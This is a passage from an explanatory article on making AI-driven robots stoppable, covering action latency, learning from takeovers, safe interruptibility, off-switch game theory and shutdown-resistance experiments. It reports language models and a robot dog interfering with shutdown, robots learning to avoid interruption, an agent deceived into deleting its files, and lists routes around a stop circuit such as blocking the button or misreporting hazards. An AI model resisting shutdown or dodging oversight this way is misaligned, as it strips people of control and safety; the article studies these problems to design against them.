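| Carries out 25 actions, then pauses to plan | 0.10 s | 0.40 s | 0.70 s |
| Carries out 25 actions, planning as it moves | 0.10 s | 0.35 s | 0.60 s |
| Carries out 5 actions, planning as it moves | 0.10 s | 0.15 s | 0.20 s |

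In the earlier separation example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time added 26 centimetres to the distance the robot had to keep from a person. The longest delay in the first row would add about 3.1 metres, and the longest in the last row about half a metre. Both figures assume that the model responds correctly to the first image that shows the change.

A robot that replans every five actions may move jerkily when successive plans conflict, such as when one goes above an obstacle and the next goes below it. Black and colleagues reduce this jerkiness with real-time chunking. While the model prepares a new plan, the method freezes the actions that the robot will carry out in the meantime and regenerates the rest. With their equipment, this froze about six actions, or 0.12 seconds. When they added 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server, it froze about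 16 actions, or 0.32 seconds.

With real-time chunking, the robot completed its tasks just as quickly when delay was added. An older method, which averages overlapping plans, made the arm shake so much that it triggered the protective stop. But the time taken to finish a task doesn't show how quickly the robot responds to a person. Real-time chunking keeps the movement smooth by pulling the new plan towards the old one, which could be a disadvantage when the person wants the robot to abandon the old plan.

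Lu and colleagues concentrate on reaction time instead. These models normally refine a whole chunk of actions through about ten rounds of calculation before the robot receives any of it. The group found that the first few actions need much less refinement than the later ones. Their method finishes the first action in one round and sends it to the robot while the model continues with the others. For π0.5, the average reaction time fell from 130 to 112 milliseconds on a fast graphics card and from 470 to 372 on a cheaper one. For another model, X-VLA, it fell from 600 to 229 milliseconds on the cheaper card. When they had a robot arm play table tennis, it failed to respond to incoming balls if it paused to plan.

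A manufacturer's claim that a robot runs "in real time" may not refer to reaction time. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) uses the term for a continuous supply of actions, which a robot can have while reacting slowly. According to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), the first actions a robot carries out after the model receives a new image still come from the previous chunk of planned actions. This delay varies from moment to moment. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) lists network interruptions, competition for the graphics processor and the length of the command queue among the causes. A designer working out safe distances therefore needs to know the longest delay, because an average could be badly misleading.

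A robot shouldn't wait for the model before obeying a command to stop. As soon as the command arrives, ordinary software can empty the queue and switch the robot to a stored stopping plan like the one described earlier. For a correction such as "lower", the robot could slow down along its queued path while the model replans. This would give the person more time and avoid a sudden halt.

### Learning from a person who takes over

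When a person takes over with a remote control, the software must clear the robot's queued commands, or the robot may mix them with the person's. Robots usually learn by copying people who do a task well. A small mistake can put the robot in a position that never appeared in those demonstrations, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Taking over also lets the person give the robot examples of how to recover from these positions.

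Amin and colleagues combine takeovers with the robot's own practice in a method called Recap. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong. A second model then learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Recap uses these predictions to judge the robot's actions:

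advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken.

Suppose the model predicts 400 steps remaining, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The advantage is 400 − 320 − 50 = 30, so the robot is progressing faster than expected. If the second prediction is 390, the advantage is −40, perhaps because the robot has dropped something. Recap labels actions "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and trains the robot policy on both. When the robot is in use, the policy's input includes the "positive" label, which steers it towards the better actions.

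Everything the expert does during a takeover gets the positive label, regardless of the predictions. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always make good corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* uses the same rule for its shop robots. A household robot would learn from less careful teachers. A parent who grabs the controls and jerks a pot away from a child may well spill the water, and the robot would train on that jerk as good handling. People at home would need an easy way to mark a takeover as an emergency that the robot shouldn't copy.

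Adding practice on the real robot more than doubled the number of espresso-making and varied laundry-folding tasks π∗0.6 completed in an hour and roughly halved its failures on them. For assembling cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which a person took over, in each of two rounds. The robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round than at the start, but about twice as many after the second. It folded and labelled boxes within a ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. The company that built the model reported these results.

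It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the takeovers. On an easier laundry task, the robot completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds of practice without any human corrections. In another test, unaided practice removed one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues expect takeovers to fix large mistakes but not finer points such as speed, partly because a takeover disrupts the task and even experts don't correct consistently. Takeovers also require a lot of an expert's time. If all 360 attempts had lasted the full ten minutes, an expert would have had to watch for 60 hours in each round.

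### What interruptions can teach by accident

A robot that learns from experience may also learn unintended lessons from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and whenever the robot is outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing.

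If the robot scores outdoor work by what actually happened, interruptions included, the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Interruptions reduce the value of outdoor work to less than the 0.6 the robot gets for indoor work, so it learns to stay indoors. This happens once people interrupt more than 40% of its outdoor trips. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but shutting it down has taught it to avoid the more important job. If the robot instead scores outdoor work as though nobody will interrupt it again, the value is 1, and it keeps going out.

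Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't distort what it eventually learns. They want the robot neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Part of their solution is to have the robot's software treat an interruption as an action the robot was forced to take, rather than as something that happens in the world, like rain.

Whether interruptions affect what a robot learns depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods of learning from rewards, both estimate how much each action is worth in each situation. Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from the action the robot actually takes next. The robot carries a box half the time, which is worth 1, and is forced to shut down the other half, which is worth 0, so the estimate settles at 0.5. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even if the robot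 was forced to do something else. The best action is still carrying a box, so the estimate settles at 1. Orseau and Armstrong also modify Sarsa so that, after an interruption, it uses the action the robot would have chosen.

| How the software records the shutdown | Q-learning | Ordinary Sarsa | Modified Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an event in the world | 0.5, stays in | 0.5, stays in | 0.5, stays in |
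| As a forced action | 1, goes out | 0.5, stays in | 1, goes out |

The table shows the long-run value of going outside, without the discount these algorithms usually apply to later rewards. The first row matters in practice because Q-learning doesn't protect a robot whose software records a shutdown as an ordinary failed trip.

The proofs for Q-learning and modified Sarsa rely on further assumptions. The number of situations must be finite, and the robot must be able to get from any situation to any other. A household robot that breaks a vase fails the second condition, because it can't return to the situation before the vase broke. The robot must also keep trying every action in every situation forever, while its updates gradually get smaller.

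That requirement conflicts with the emergency stop, because a robot that is always interrupted in some situation can never learn what would have happened otherwise. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some interruptions during training, but less often over time. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, the chance of ignoring the button is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. After 100 visits it would ignore one press in ten, and after 10,000 visits one in a hundred. Ignoring the button is harmless in a simulation but would be unacceptable in a robot carrying hot water past a child. An emergency stop has to work every time, so a real robot would have to get this experience in simulation or do without the guarantee.

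Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has given the robot the correct reward. Bajcsy and colleagues instead assume that when someone pushes the robot, its objective is wrong. Each assumption suits a different kind of intervention. A robot stopped because of rain should not change how much outdoor work is worth, but if someone pushes its arm to lower a mug, it should change the weight on height. Learning from every intervention may lead a robot to avoid useful work, but it will repeat its mistakes if it learns from none. The software therefore needs to record why a person stepped in, or at least whether they meant to stop the robot or correct it.

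Deleting every interrupted attempt from the training data isn't a reliable fix, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a robot takes a corner too fast, and people stop it whenever a child is nearby. If engineers delete those attempts, only the trips with no child nearby remain, and taking the corner fast looks harmless.

A robot that learns as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to prepare for an interruption. It might carry a full pot too fast to stop without spilling, because it doesn't account for being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong raise a related problem with scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly 2 a.m. shutdown, when the robot should finish or secure its work first. They say this may need a completely different solution. For unscheduled stops, designers can limit the robot's speed and posture directly, so that it can always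 stop safely whatever it has learned about interruptions.

### How robot training departs from the proofs

The proofs cover simple learners that keep a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any predictable environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust a robot's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Current robot policies are large neural networks that learn from a limited number of attempts, so they don't have the table of values or the endless exploration that the proofs assume.

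Recap's way of estimating value also appears closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning. Its second model learns from how attempts turned out, including the parts where a person was in control. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a method that could value actions independently of how the attempt went would be better in principle, but say they chose theirs for its simplicity and reliability. They measured speed and success, so their results don't show whether the robot came to avoid or seek human intervention.

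The bias could go either way. Suppose a delivery robot can take a 400-step route through the kitchen or a 600-step route through the hall, and engineers count each trip that someone stops as a failure costing 1,000 steps. If people stop 40% of the kitchen trips, the average cost of that route is

0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 640 steps.

The training would then make the robot more likely to choose the hall. That is a good result if people stopped the robot because a toddler plays in the kitchen, but not if they were only testing the stop button.

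Takeovers can have the opposite effect. If the robot often grips a cup badly and an expert always takes over, those attempts end in success. The second model may then learn that a bad grip usually leads to a finished task, making the robot less likely to avoid one. In a home with no expert watching, the same grip would end with a broken cup.

Recap gives engineers a chance to deal with this bias because the robot doesn't learn while it works. They collect a batch of attempts, retrain the models and repeat, so they can check how each stop and rescue was labelled before the robot learns from it. They could also test for the bias by training two copies of a policy on the same attempts, one with the stopped trips counted as failures and one with those trips scored as if nobody had intervened. If the first copy avoids the kitchen and the second doesn't, the stops have changed the robot's behaviour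 more than the person pressing the button intended.

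## Would an AI-driven robot have a reason to resist shutdown?

The delivery robot that switches to the hall avoids being stopped only because of how engineers scored its earlier trips. A robot whose planner can predict the effects of its actions might avoid being stopped even without that history. If it predicts that someone will switch it off before the pot reaches the sink, an action that would prevent the shutdown may score higher.

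### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for getting a pot to the sink and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving its off switch alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, while disabling the switch is worth 10. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. The same is true if the points are for folding laundry or patrolling a warehouse, because a robot that is off can't do those jobs either.

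*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in response to people who thought a machine would resist shutdown only if someone gave it an instinct for self-preservation. In this literature, saying that a robot "prefers" to stay on means only that it picks actions that keep it on, whether or not it has feelings.

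Thorstad objects that the argument considers one goal at a time. If the same robot also loses 15 points for overriding a person, disabling the button is worth −5 and leaving it alone is still worth 8. Whether a robot gains from staying on therefore depends on everything it values and how strongly. The usual reply is that designers can't be sure how strongly a trained robot values each thing, especially in situations that never came up in training.

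Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar gave that reply a mathematical form in 2023. As Thorstad explains, they assume that training is equally likely to give the robot any set of values that fits it. One of these sets may make shutting down the best choice in some new situation. Swapping the value it places on being off with the value it places on a state the robot could keep returning to produces another set that fits the training just as well. Under the new set, a robot that cares enough about the future will stay on. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of possible robots that would shut down.

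Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because trained models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen an albino one. He seems right that "equally likely" is too pessimistic. But robots don't always apply what they have learned to new situations. In the experiments with robot arms, models carried out dangerous requests that they had refused in a chat.

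### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. Say it is considering carrying the pot past a child. The action is worth +10 to the parent with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can act at once and bypass the parent, which is worth

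0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Or it can announce what it plans to do and wait. A parent who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 points by deferring because the parent stops the action when it would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, deferring is worth 9.9 points and acting 9.8.

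The result depends on the robot treating the button as evidence. If the robot believed its owner pressed the button at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act than to wait for the owner's decision.

Real people fall somewhere between faultless and random. If the parent makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

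0.6 × 10(1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10)e = 6 − 10e.

The value of deferring falls to 2, the same as the value of acting, when e reaches 0.4, so a parent who errs 40% of the time is no help to this robot. For the robot that is 99% sure, the limit is an error rate of 1%. With these symmetrical payoffs, deferring has no advantage once the person errs as often as the robot expects to err.

An overconfident robot is dangerous, but a robot can be right to distrust the person who can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

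The paper also models people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of its formula, a person chooses wrongly 12% of the time when the better option is worth 10 points more, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1 point more. A robot using this model would defer to the parent more readily about the child than about which cupboard to use.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people can look less reliable than they are. Suppose a robot keeps asking someone to choose between a wet carpet and a late dinner, and the person can't rank them. The answers will vary, and the robot may read the variation as error. In their model, a robot that is certain of what this person values would then never defer. They recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the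 options.

Making robots extremely unsure of themselves for safety would make them less useful, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by waiting. If it loses more than 4 points waiting for an answer, it does better not to ask, even if the parent never makes a mistake. A robot that had to ask permission for every movement could easily lose that much.

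### When switching off does damage

In the original game, switching the robot off costs nothing. For a humanoid that falls when it loses power, suppose it costs 5 points. Deferring to a faultless parent is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

Acting is still worth 2, so the advantage of deferring has halved. The robot is also less tolerant of human error, because every needless press now makes it fall. If e is again the parent's error rate, deferring is worth 4 − 11e, which drops to 2 when the parent errs about 18% of the time.

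| Cost of switching off | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 35% |
| 5 | 4 | 18% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% |

In the last row, stopping does as much damage as the bad action, so a parent who makes no mistakes gains nothing by pressing the button, and the robot gains nothing by asking.

The robot in this example hesitates because the fall would harm the parent's interests, and it would hesitate even if it had exactly the values its designers intended. A gentler stop removes much of that reason. If the robot can kneel before its power goes off, and this reduces the harm from 5 to 1, it can accept shutdown from a parent who errs nearly twice as often. Work on brakes and balance therefore also affects whether a robot has a reason to resist shutdown, which the theoretical papers leave out.

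### What one side knows and the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows whether the robot's action is good. But a robot with a laser scanner may detect a child behind the counter whom the parent can't see, while the parent may know that the pot has a loose handle. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

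Their main example involves deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. An assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
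| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code:

(3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

So in the best arrangement, the assistant acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 does best to refuse every time, because they can't tell the code that works from the code that would crash the computer. The whole gain from not always asking comes from running the older code on version 1.0, which is worth +3.

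The assistant can always defer without loss if the person has all the information it has, and it never needs to defer if it has all the information the person has. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less. Adding a limited channel for messages between them can have the same effect.

A household robot could avoid the problem by passing on everything it has detected, since the parent could then safely have the final say. That might work for a plan the robot announces in advance, but it won't help much when a child is running towards the pot, because the parent has no time to read a report. The model is also simpler than a real kitchen, since it has a single decision, a rational person and no downside to asking.

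### Making the robot indifferent

Soares and colleagues considered a different approach, called utility indifference. The designer gives the robot exactly as many points for being switched off as it would otherwise have expected to earn. If finishing the trip is worth 10 points, the robot also gets 10 for being switched off, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown.

The award for being shut down has to exactly equal what the robot could have earned by continuing to work. If that is 10 points, the robot does slightly better by preventing the button press when the award is 9, and better by provoking a press when the award is 11, perhaps by driving at the furniture until someone stops it. The robot's estimate of what it could have earned changes from moment to moment, so the award has to change too.

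Even a perfect award gives the robot no reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, at best, this method leaves a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Any small advantage can then decide what it does. If the quickest route to the sink scrapes the switch off against a door frame and saves a tenth of a point, the robot takes that route. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds that indifference doesn't make a robot honest, or ensure that any machine it builds or sets to work will also accept shutdown. Safely interruptible learning has the same gaps.

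A designer could add incentives for honesty and for keeping the button working. But each incentive would have to outweigh whatever the robot could gain by ignoring it, so the design would no longer rely on indifference alone.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 why a middle way is hard to find. Suppose his robot has a 30% chance of someone pressing its shutdown button if it does nothing. It can lower that chance to 10% by interfering, or raise it to 90% by trying to get someone to press the button. Staying on is worth 10 points to the robot.

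| Option | Value if being off is worth 4 | Value if being off is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| Make a press less likely | **9.4** | 10.2 |
| Make a press more likely | 4.6 | **11.8** |

Leaving the button alone is never the best choice in this table. Thornley proves that this holds generally under six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory, such as that the robot's preferences aren't circular. The robot will try to prevent a press if it prefers the result of staying on, and to cause one if it prefers the result of being off. Benavoli and colleagues summarise his other main result: a robot discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. For example, a robot that can tell a good route from a slightly better one will rarely find being on and being off exactly equal.

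Thorstad challenges the assumption that the robot cares only about what happens after it interferes with the shutdown button, not about the interference itself. He compares the robot with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. The request changes what the dog prefers. A robot that cares about people's wishes could change its preferences in the same way.

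A request also gives the robot information. In the kitchen example, the robot starts out 60% sure that its action is good. If a parent who errs 10% of the time then shouts "stop", the probability that the action is good falls to

(0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 14%.

Carrying on is now worth about −7.1, worse than even the −5 for falling over, so the robot has good reason to stop without a rule requiring it. If the parent errs 20% of the time, carrying on is worth about −4.5, so the robot would accept a gentle stop but not one that made it fall.

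Thornley answers that it would be difficult to train a robot to dislike interfering with its shutdown button in every situation. Thorstad replies that the robot needs this training only if it is otherwise inclined to ignore people, which nobody has shown. But he is mainly concerned with catastrophes, and a robot that gives considerable weight to what people want can still injure a child if it misjudges how urgent a shout is.

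Thornley proposes building robots that lack preferences about how long they run. Such a robot compares two plans only if they last equally long. It would choose the better of two five-minute plans, but would have no preference between a two-minute plan and a five-minute one. This is more robust than indifference, because slightly improving one plan would break an exact tie but wouldn't create a preference between plans the robot doesn't compare.

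Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents this way. In their tests, an agent moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that delayed its shutdown. The training rewarded it for choosing between short and long runs at random, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever run it got. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

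Thorstad objects that the scores leave out a loss. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. An ordinary agent delays its shutdown and collects ten. Cullen's agent collects 5.5 on average, yet it can still get a perfect score because it collects every coin available in each run. The more coins the long run offers, the larger the loss. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

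On a real robot, the designer would also have to define when a run ends. If a flat battery ends the run, the robot might be as likely to skip its charger as to use it. If cutting the power ends the run, the robot would have no preference between dropping the pot now and taking three more seconds to put it down, because those runs differ in length. The designer could avoid this by treating the stopping routine as a step that happens after the run and that the robot doesn't choose.

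### Ranking obedience above the task

Another approach is to make obeying a stop command more important than any task. The simplest version gives the robot a bonus for obeying. But if the bonus is 50 points and each task is worth 10, a robot with six tasks left gains 60 by ignoring the command. A bonus of 1,000 fails once 101 tasks are left. An infinite bonus outweighs any number of tasks, but it makes the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8 and the robot can't rank its tasks.

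Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexical ranking. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the person's instruction about shutdown. Only if they tie does it compare them by how well they do the task. This means the robot can't make up for ignoring a command by finishing more tasks.

They advise engineers to build in the top rank and have the robot learn only the lower one. If a robot learns both from examples that don't record whether the person had asked for a stop, it picks up whichever choice was more common. It may then resist every shutdown or try to cause one. They leave the question of how to build such a ranking into a real system to future work.

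*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, ranks five things in order:

1. waiting for a person's approval
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing the task

Nayebi can use finite weights because he limits how much any task can be worth. If the limit is 10 points either way, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy his conditions under the simplest assumption about irreversible effects. A robot that acts without approval loses 86 points on the top item, because its score there falls from +1 to −1. The most it could gain from lying, irreversible effects and the task combined is 85. He also proves that if the robot learns these values slightly wrong, the chance of a violation stays within a limit that depends on the size of the error.

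Nayebi's proof fits a robot less well than a chatbot. A policy that issues 50 movement commands a second can't wait for a person to approve each one, so the person would have to approve whole plans. Nayebi lists robotic control among the areas that need more work, because a robot's possible movements form a continuous range.

He also proves that a robot can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, he assumes, among other things, that switching the robot off isn't harmful on average. That assumption may be false for a humanoid that falls whenever it loses power. The proof that it defers would still hold, so the robot would wait for the parent's decision, but if the parent switched it off, it would fall on the child.

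Strict rankings are also rigid. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and so refuses to drive out for coffee, because any drive carries a small risk of killing someone. They argue that a shutdown command is easier to rank first because it is clear what it requires. They also say that switching off an aircraft's autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot can take over, and that other systems need a similar backup that can bring them to a safe state.

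A walking robot has no pilot to take over its balance, so the top rank should require it to carry out a tested stopping routine that ends with cutting the power. A proof that a robot obeys is only as good as the definition of what it must do. For example, Holtman designed agents that provably meet all of Soares and colleagues' formal conditions, but later found a case where such an agent was still less corrigible than desired.

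### Shutdown that depends on the circumstances

Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem doesn't require a robot to shut down on request in every situation. The designer specifies a set of circumstances, C, in which the robot must shut down when someone asks and must not try to prevent the request. Otherwise it should do its job competently. Thorstad uses C to single out potential catastrophes, but a robot designer could use it to describe the robot's physical situation. For a robot that lifts patients, C might cover every moment when it isn't supporting someone's weight.

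This creates a loophole if the AI model decides whether C applies. The model could ignore the button because it mistook a laundry bag for a patient, or because it had learned to avoid interruptions. A load sensor in the arm could instead send its readings directly to the safety controller. It would also be safer if the circumstances affected only how the robot stops, not whether it stops. A robot carrying a patient would hold still and then lower them slowly, while one with empty arms would kneel and cut the power. In both cases, obeying the button would take priority over the task.

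### What experiments have found

In Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, a robot dog controlled by a large language model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Because there were only ten physical trials, the 95% interval for that result is wide, from roughly 11% to 60%. The interval for the simulated result is about 42% to 62%, so the two results are compatible. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour less common, but it still happened in some simulated trials.

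There is much more evidence from text-only tests. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models, which had to solve simple problems on a computer that was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules and where a robot manufacturer would probably put this one.

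Researchers at Google DeepMind think the models resisted because their instructions didn't make clear that shutting down mattered more than finishing the task. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers told them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated the test on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none of 100 with clearer ones. Zero in 100 is still consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 3%.

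Clearer wording didn't eliminate shutdown resistance in every test. According to Thorstad's account of Schlatter and colleagues' results, a request to comply in the user's message reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time even when told that shutdown took priority over all other instructions. Thorstad draws the opposite conclusion from the same results, because one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the problem. These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

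Ambiguous instructions plausibly explain most of the text-only results, which makes a hidden drive for self-preservation less likely. This explanation is less reassuring for a robot, because a frightened parent shouts "stop" or "no, not there" without explaining which instruction takes priority. If a robot obeys only carefully worded commands, for whatever reason, it will fail when people most need it to stop.

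### A stop circuit the model can't reach

An independent safety controller makes much of this theory less urgent for one kind of resistance, tampering with the stop circuit. If the AI model can't change the circuit, it can't lower the chance that pressing the button will work. In the example based on Thornley's theorem, tampering gained the robot 1.2 points by reducing the chance of shutdown from 30% to 10%, but it would gain nothing if the model couldn't change the circuit. This protection doesn't depend on what the robot values, how sure it is or how well its instructions are worded. It also holds if an attacker rewrites the model, a case in which Nayebi proves that no general test can determine whether the altered system will ever misbehave.

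But a robot could avoid being stopped without touching the circuit, by discouraging a person from pressing the button or keeping them from reaching it.

| What the robot could still do | Why the circuit doesn't prevent it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Stand with its button against a wall | Nobody can press it | A second button on the wall or on a handset |
| Report that the water is lukewarm | The parent decides not to press | A temperature reading that doesn't pass through the model |
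| Move before anyone can react | The press comes too late | A speed limit in the safety controller |
| Keep hold of something that will spill | Stopping now does more damage | A gentler stop, and limits on what it carries near people |

None of these requires a plan to resist. A robot might learn the last one by accident if people interrupted it less often when its hands were full. In the off-switch game, the effect is the same as raising the penalty for switching off from 0 to 10. At that point, even a person who never makes mistakes has no reason to press the button, although the circuit still works perfectly.

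Engineers could test for this by running the robot with and without a person near the stop button. If the person's presence increases the time the robot spends in positions where it is hard to stop safely, the robot has learned a way around the stop circuit, even if its training was not meant to teach it one.

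## Who may stop a robot, and will they act in time?

If a robot can learn to stand with its stop button against a wall, a second button elsewhere in the room is a cheap remedy. But it helps only if someone nearby is allowed to press it and does so in time. A designer can decide who is allowed, but getting people to act is harder, and the evidence from escalators, cockpits and laboratories is not encouraging.

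### Open and restricted stops

Anyone present can use an open stop, such as the red button beside an escalator. A restricted stop works only for certain people, such as the owner, a trained operator, or a remote supervisor who has logged in. Chemical plants restrict their stops because a sudden halt can release heat, pressure or toxic gas. Perez explains that American rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". An open stop suits a wheeled robot with empty hands better than a robot lifting someone out of bed, because a sudden halt during the lift could be dangerous.

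Perez also describes a kitchen where an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat. The only person there is a child who has no account on the system, and the oven has no mechanical stop that anyone can use. A robot that accepted stop commands only from its owner's phone would leave the child just as helpless.

| Person | If anyone can stop the robot | If only authorised people can |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Can stop a robot that is about to hurt them, but may also press the button as a game | Has to find an adult first |
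| Visitor | Can act at once if the button is easy to recognise | Can't stop the robot even if it has trapped their sleeve |
| Patient with dementia | Can refuse to let the robot handle them, but may stop a lift halfway | The robot may carry on handling someone who wants it to stop |
| Thief | Can halt a delivery robot and take the parcel | Has to block the robot or pick it up |
| Police officer | Can make the robot safe without finding its owner | Has to reach the operator while the robot keeps moving |

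Theft is a weaker reason than it seems for restricting who may press a delivery robot's stop button. A robot that stops for pedestrians will also stop for a thief who stands in front of it. A good lock on the parcel compartment would protect the parcels better.

The patient is the hardest case, because someone with dementia may forget why the robot is there and press the stop button every time it approaches. They may also press it because the robot is hurting them, and a robot probably can't distinguish the two. Letting the patient stop the robot still seems right, as long as the button makes the robot hold the patient and then lower them slowly instead of letting go. The button should also call a carer, since the patient may not be able to explain what happened.

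Police have already had to deal with a humanoid robot in public. Kalinga TV's *Humanoid robot escorted away by police in Macau after startling elderly woman* (2026) reports that a Unitree G1 came up behind a woman of about 70, who screamed. It didn't touch her, but she went for a medical check. Officers led the robot away and later returned it to its operator. The account relies on a viral video, and it is unclear whether the officers could have stopped the robot without the operator. If a robot is working alone, an officer needs a visible stop button or a phone number that someone answers, just as emergency crews need them for driverless cars.

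Letting anyone stop a robot is the better default, because mistaken stops mostly waste time or damage property, whereas restricting who can stop it can leave someone unable to prevent an injury. If stopping the robot is dangerous, designers should first try to make it stop more gently, and restrict who can stop it only if that fails.

### Anyone may stop it, but not restart it

A common compromise lets anyone stop the robot but allows only an authorised person to restart it, redirect it or take it over. ISO 13850 requires a deliberate reset after an emergency stop. The compromise adds a check, such as a key or a code, on who restarts the robot, because a mistaken restart is usually more dangerous than a mistaken stop.

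Corrections fall somewhere in between. A visitor should be able to push a robot's arm away, but if the robot learns from pushes, a visitor's push shouldn't change how it behaves the next day. The owner could approve any lasting change later.

In some industries, a trained person decides whether an alarm warrants a stop. After a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. On railways, passengers can raise an alarm, which drivers and controllers then check. Most homes have no trained person on duty, so a household robot should stop as soon as someone raises an alarm, and any checking should happen afterwards.

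The compromise works best for physical buttons. Anyone who can reach a button on the robot is close enough for the robot to hurt them, which is a good reason to let them stop it. Someone sending a message over the internet may be in another country, so the robot should check who they are, even if the message is only a command to stop. Perez describes a software agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had simply changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop button that anyone can press should therefore only stop the robot, without unlocking a compartment, erasing records or giving anyone control.

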